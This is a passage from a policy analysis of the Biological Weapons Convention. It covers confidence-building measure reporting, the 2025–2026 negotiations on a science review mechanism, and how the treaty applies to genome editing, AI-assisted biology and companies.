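Nobody formally checks the returns for accuracy. Interviewees thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, and they particularly distrusted some countries' returns. They also blamed inaccuracies on honest mistakes and differing ideas of what counts as biodefense. Even a false return commits a government to an account, which is useful if others test it, as UNSCOM tested Iraq's.

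A government with doubts can raise them privately under Article V, but other states may never hear the answer. No rules determine when an answer is good enough. Lentzos gave the example of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government believed it had met its obligation by offering an explanation, while the US government insisted that the obligation remained until it received one it could accept.

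Lentzos suggested that states parties review the returns together each year, in private at first. Ralf Trapp, who had worked at the chemical weapons organization in The Hague, warned that such reviews might stay superficial. But he had seen governments there talk surprisingly openly when they discussed how they were carrying out the treaty and what help they needed, rather than whether they were complying. His experience is a good practical argument for software, which governments can discuss without accusing one another.

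Shearer's interviewees also shared some of Koblentz and Chevrier's complaints about the forms. Several thought parts of the forms were outdated, since scientific publications and outbreak reports are now online. They suggested replacing lists of papers with descriptions of research programs, and lists of laws with accounts of how governments apply them. But they repeatedly warned that extra work could drive states away. Koblentz and Chevrier had expected a wider scope to attract participants. If the interviewees are right, governments would also have to be allowed to drop some of what they already report.

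The first return takes by far the most effort and, encouragingly, states that submit one tend to continue. Of the 128 that had done so by 2020, 88 took part in at least half of the years that followed.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The proposals now before governments deal more with procedure than content. Under the BWC Working Group draft of October 2025, the support unit would train officials, build a network of experts to help them and compile factual information from the returns. States that struggle to complete their returns could submit them in stages. States parties would review the forms every five years, starting at the Tenth Review Conference. A new platform would collect lessons from voluntary visits and similar exercises, which would not replace verification.

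Koblentz and Chevrier asked for new content in 2011, and this draft would give states parties a regular occasion to discuss it. Koblentz does not appear to have commented on the draft.

Governments want different things from such a review. Russia wants states to declare plants that make animal vaccines, in addition to filling in its proposed form on military work abroad, so its changes would mostly lengthen the list of hardware that states declare. Some of Shearer's interviewees thought the Russian proposals were politically motivated and feared that the form on overseas work would cast suspicion on ordinary scientific cooperation. Switzerland wanted the support unit to analyze the substance of the returns, and suggested that some CBMs might one day become binding declarations. Iran saw no need for a new way of updating the forms and did not want the unit to use open sources.

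Delegates reached a compromise on the last afternoon of the August 2026 session. According to CBW Events, Peru's text was meant to balance changes to the forms against voluntary measures. Australia, whose small delegation had been unable to attend every group, first asked for more time, then withdrew its reservation. Meyer, the chair, welcomed the agreement on paragraph 13, according to a United Nations transcript. The paragraph, like the rest of the report, remains provisional.

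Specialists outside the negotiations have been more ambitious. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) call the CBMs "necessary but insufficient". They want to modernize the forms, try out site visits at which experts collect samples and data, and create a joint process for assessing compliance.

NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) comes closest to the 2011 software idea. It proposes classifying facilities by technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, using evidence such as whether a laboratory has a biosafety committee, trains and vets its staff, and accepts audits. Koblentz and Chevrier wanted governments to describe their oversight, whereas this framework would grade it facility by facility. Under it, a badly run but innocent laboratory could look worse than an illicit one with its paperwork in order.

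## Keeping the treaty up to date with biotechnology and AI

The ban may cover organisms and toxins that nobody could make in 1972, but members still have to notice what has changed and respond to it. Koblentz is confident that the ban's legal scope is broad enough but pessimistic about members' response, a view he and Lentzos set out in their 2022 article, *A Plan B to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

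### What Article I covers

Article I covers toxins and biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a dangerous bacterium altered by genome editing, which changes an organism's DNA at chosen points, just as it does to a natural strain. In both cases, legality depends on purpose. A military program that develops the altered bacterium as a weapon breaks the treaty even if it never builds a stockpile.

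The same reasoning applies if AI software designs a poisonous protein that doesn't exist in nature. A state that makes the protein for hostile purposes violates Article I just as if it had extracted a poison from a plant. A government might argue that a wholly new molecule isn't a "toxin", because the treaty doesn't define the word and review conferences have explained it by referring to natural poisons and synthetic versions of them. The government would gain little from this argument, since the Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar test of purpose to toxic chemicals in general.

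A design on a computer is harder to classify. A state that commissions a design for a weapon is already developing the weapon. But a university that publishes a design for medical research does not violate the treaty, even if someone later misuses it.

According to the Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, participants at a September 2015 meeting in Warsaw on science and the treaty also found no development that the treaty would fail to cover. But they concluded that the technological barriers to acquiring and using a biological weapon had "significantly eroded" since the 2011 review conference.

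NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) disagrees about the law, arguing that technology is outpacing the treaty's definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It proposes extending the definition to cover damage to infrastructure and threats that combine computing and biology. The INTENT Framework, which NTI published the same month, holds that a definition based on intent is broad enough to cover genome editing, automated laboratories and AI design.

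The INTENT Framework has the better argument wherever a living thing or a poison is involved. A microbe bred to ruin an enemy's fuel is a biological agent without a peaceful justification, so the treaty already bans it. Hacking a laboratory's computers falls outside Article I, but an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, and members could end up with different definitions of a biological weapon.

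In March 2023, a few months after the Ninth Review Conference, Koblentz complained that governments would not even confirm that Article I includes agents produced or modified with emerging technologies such as genome editing. He called it "worrisome that states parties can't agree on relatively simple propositions", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Can a 1975 bioweapons ban handle today's biothreats?* (2023).

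In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference declared that Article I covers all natural, artificial and altered agents and toxins. A later conference's failure to repeat that declaration does little legal damage, because it doesn't cancel the original. Koblentz's complaint matters more as evidence about the members, who will struggle to agree on anything new if they cannot restate what they agreed in 2006.

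### How members review science now

In *It's Time to Modernize the Bioweapons Convention* (2016), Lentzos and Koblentz listed "crucial contemporary debates about new developments" that the treaty's review conferences had neglected. They named five subjects:

- gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities
- pathogens with the potential to cause a pandemic
- CRISPR and other genome editing tools
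- gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population
- synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms

Most of this work is lawful. Article I permits a gain-of-function experiment, however risky, if its purpose is peaceful and the amounts are reasonable. The breadth of the ban therefore doesn't help a government decide whether such research needs tighter oversight. Members need to discuss the science to decide that, and they have had little time for it.

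Dando (2016), in *Find the time to discuss new bioweapons*, pointed out that the 2013 experts' meeting had scheduled only six hours for the subject, and warned that the treaty risked "becoming irrelevant" if it could not adapt. Tarini (2016), in *Keeping the Biological Weapons Convention relevant*, called the process "broken" just before the Eighth Review Conference. IDSA's *The Eight Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, an assessment from an Indian defense institute, reports that delegates at the conference agreed on neither structural reform nor a meaningful program of work for the next five years.

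States parties then made a modest improvement by setting aside two days a year from 2018 to 2020 for experts to review science and technology, according to a paper for the BWC Meeting of Experts (2019). The International Science Council (2025) writes that the treaty has otherwise relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations. This favors countries with many scientists of their own. The council wants a dedicated mechanism partly so that every member gets timely advice, whatever its resources.

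The long gaps between review conferences make the problem worse. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen points, months after one conference had closed and four years before the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the Ninth Review Conference opened, and the Tenth will not meet until 2027.

The treaty has also been short of money. In *Can Bill Gates rescue the Bioweapons Convention?* (2017), Koblentz and the arms control advocate Paul Walker warned that it was "in dire financial straits". They described the treaty as the world's only forum where governments, scientists, companies and campaigners could together work out how to prevent and respond to biological weapons, and said the funding crisis put that role in serious jeopardy. A new science body that depended on unreliable contributions could lapse without anybody voting to close it.

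### A standing science body

The Working Group has to design two standing bodies, one of which would review new science and advise states parties on it. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a briefing from Pugwash, an international organization of scientists, treats scientific review and advice as one of three pillars the treaty needs, along with verification and a proper institution.

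The main design dispute was over membership. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (Revill, 2023) set out three models: a body with limited participation, one open to every state party, and a hybrid. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the limited kind, a scientific advisory board of 25 experts. A committee of that size can be filled with people chosen for their knowledge and can finish a report, but governments without a seat may distrust what it writes. An open body gives every state party a voice, but it can easily turn into another diplomatic meeting, and countries with few specialists may attend but contribute little.

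The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023), which publishes Guthrie's daily reports, reported that by August 2023 a considerable majority of the speakers who stated a preference wanted a hybrid. A year later, support for the other two models had shrunk further. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2024) explained that a hybrid gave most delegates the elements they wanted, even if it included some they cared for less. Koblentz does not appear to have endorsed any of the three models. In 2022 and 2023 he criticized members' inability to respond, which any of the models might reduce.

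The text under negotiation in August 2026 provides for a Review Group to discuss topics and a Reporting Committee with appointed members. It also allows temporary working groups, which "may be established for a specific time" (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2026). If members wanted to know what protein-design software means for the treaty, the Review Group could take up the subject and a temporary group of specialists could study it for, say, a year. The Reporting Committee would presumably write up the findings for states parties. The mechanism would only advise them, and they would decide whether to act.

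During the August session, delegates agreed on the paragraph about the Review Group's topics and on the composition of the Reporting Committee, including how to replace members who leave. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2026) noted that states parties would meet "informally" to choose replacements because a formal meeting would cost money.

Delegations disagreed more about how often the body should report. Some wanted timely annual reports, while others wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider them. Waiting for the review conference would have recreated much of the delay the mechanism is supposed to end. By the close of the session, negotiators had moved toward annual reports and periodic compilations for review conferences, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

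Delegations have long agreed that the experts should serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, but they have not agreed on what to do about an expert who hides a conflict of interest or whether the nominating state would share the blame. Some feared that conflict-of-interest declarations would be ineffective without penalties. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, observed in CBW Events that a false one can damage a scientist's reputation and future funding.

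According to the same reports, only the United States did not accept compromise wording on geography and gender in the selection of experts. Niger had proposed that the membership should reflect "equitable geographical representation", and many other delegations supported the proposal.

Consensus is a more serious obstacle. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) explained that scientists use the word to mean broad agreement, while diplomats use it to mean that nobody actively objects. If the experts' reports required consensus in the diplomatic sense, one member could keep out an unwelcome finding. A report that recorded both the majority view and the dissent would be more useful, and would fit the widely shared wish for science to lead the process. The chair postponed the question of consensus in August 2026.

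Delegates had also asked whether the mechanism should study verification. Some feared this would duplicate the work of another group that might be studying it at the same time. But advances in detection are scientific developments too, and leaving them out would deprive members of advice on one of their hardest problems.

The draft would have the review conference examine the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate, according to a United Nations transcript. A trial period may reassure doubtful governments, but it may also give them a second chance to end the mechanism, because a single state could block renewal under the consensus rule.

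One state can block agreement, as Russia did in December 2024 over the science and cooperation mechanisms, according to Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025), the chair had proposed that a Special Conference adopt both mechanisms, which could have avoided a wait until 2027. Yet Russia itself had proposed a scientific advisory committee in 2016, so it evidently does not object to scientific advice as such.

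Besides the mechanism, the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft lists more immediate measures on science, nearly all of them voluntary. It encourages states to scan for technologies that could be misused, share their assessments and promote codes of conduct for scientists. The treaty's support unit would also be asked to gather views from a regionally balanced set of experts, within existing resources.

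Delegates are getting some scientific advice without a permanent advisory body. During the August session, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the support unit held two discussions on science and the treaty as part of a joint series of technical briefs (UNIDIR, 2026). Such work can inform delegates but can't oblige them to take up a subject.

### AI and biological risk

Koblentz's remarks of November 2022 and March 2023 concern genome editing and newer biotechnology and don't mention AI. The wording he wanted in 2023 would still cover an organism designed with AI, since AI is an emerging technology for producing or modifying agents. His argument for better treaty mechanisms also doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, because members need a way to find out whether it is.

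Meyer opened the August 2026 negotiating session by citing recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' understanding of how to govern them. On 7 December Guterres told delegates that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means of developing biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also pointed out that the treaty has no permanent body to assess science.

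Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* describes several dangers that worry people about AI and biology: design tools that might help create new biological weapons, automated laboratories that customers can use remotely, and chatbots that might give more people the knowledge to work with dangerous pathogens. Design tools probably matter most to governments and trained scientists, while chatbots could matter more to amateurs, so evidence about one danger doesn't settle how serious the others are.

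The best experimental evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work is fairly reassuring, at least for older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from AI models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

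The trial suggests that practical skill was still a large obstacle for novices in 2025. But so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and AI models have become much more capable since. It also did not test how AI affects the work of trained biologists, who would be more useful to a state program.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that existing models already raise the danger. They think safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge, hands-on skill that cannot be learned from instructions. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

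One man's success with chemistry tells us little about how often amateurs would succeed with biology. But it does show a limit of the trial, which measured how ordinary novices perform. Governments have to worry about the rare person who is unusually capable and persistent, and average results can hide such a person. The two pieces of evidence are compatible, and together they are a better reason to keep testing with current models than to be confident in either direction.

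AI also has defensive uses. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense urged the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. A science body under the treaty would have to weigh these benefits too, or developing countries might add AI to their complaints under Article X.

### Companies and individuals

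The treaty binds governments, so companies that train AI models or sell synthetic DNA, and scientists working alone, have no direct obligations under it. It applies to them indirectly, through the national laws that Article IV requires, such as the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which became law in May 1990. Article III also forbids states from helping anyone else acquire biological weapons.

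Koblentz has worked on this issue outside the treaty negotiations. He co-wrote *Editing Biosecurity* (2018), a study of how to govern genome editing, with five others. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of CBRN Terrorism* (2020), he examined the misuse of new technology by terrorists, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. In both areas, the treaty's effect is limited by what its members' own laws do.

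Those laws are uneven. VERTIC, a London organization that keeps a database of more than 1,500 relevant laws and regulations, found in 2023 that there were still gaps in how states parties carry out the treaty at home. A criminal ban on biological weapons is also not enough by itself. It allows prosecutors to punish somebody who builds one, but it may not require DNA suppliers to check their customers or AI companies to test models before releasing them.

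Suppose a company in one country publishes an AI model and a person in another uses it to pursue a biological weapon. The user is breaking the law if the second country has properly banned such weapons. The company has probably not violated Article I of the treaty, because it had no hostile purpose. The article's focus on purpose makes it adaptable but poorly suited to dealing with carelessness. The company's government might have failed in its duty to prevent misuse, but each state largely decides for itself which preventive measures are necessary.

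States parties could narrow this gap without amending the treaty. They could agree on what a reasonable national law should require of DNA suppliers, laboratories and AI developers, help poorer members adopt it, and report on its enforcement in their yearly declarations, much as Koblentz and Chevrier proposed in 2011 for other biological work. Under the October 2025 draft, states should consider their national circumstances and relevant international instruments when they develop measures against the misuse of emerging technologies, but the draft sets no common minimum.

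Countries have disagreed even over voluntary standards. The draft welcomed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, as one useful model. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference. Iran wanted the group only to "take note" of the guidelines, while China, which had earlier sought an endorsement, said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

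A treaty body would also need knowledge that many governments lack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology that included people from industry as well as universities and government. The science mechanism would need similar access to companies, and rules strict enough to stop them from steering its advice.

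The "minilateral" approach that Koblentz and Lentzos recommended in 2022 could be faster, because a few willing countries could set common rules for their own companies without waiting for every member of the treaty. But Dando argued in 2016 that national codes and oversight were unlikely to work without the BWC's involvement. A small group could still try out rules that the full membership might later adopt. For AI, though, the group would leave out many of the leading developers unless it included both the United States and China.
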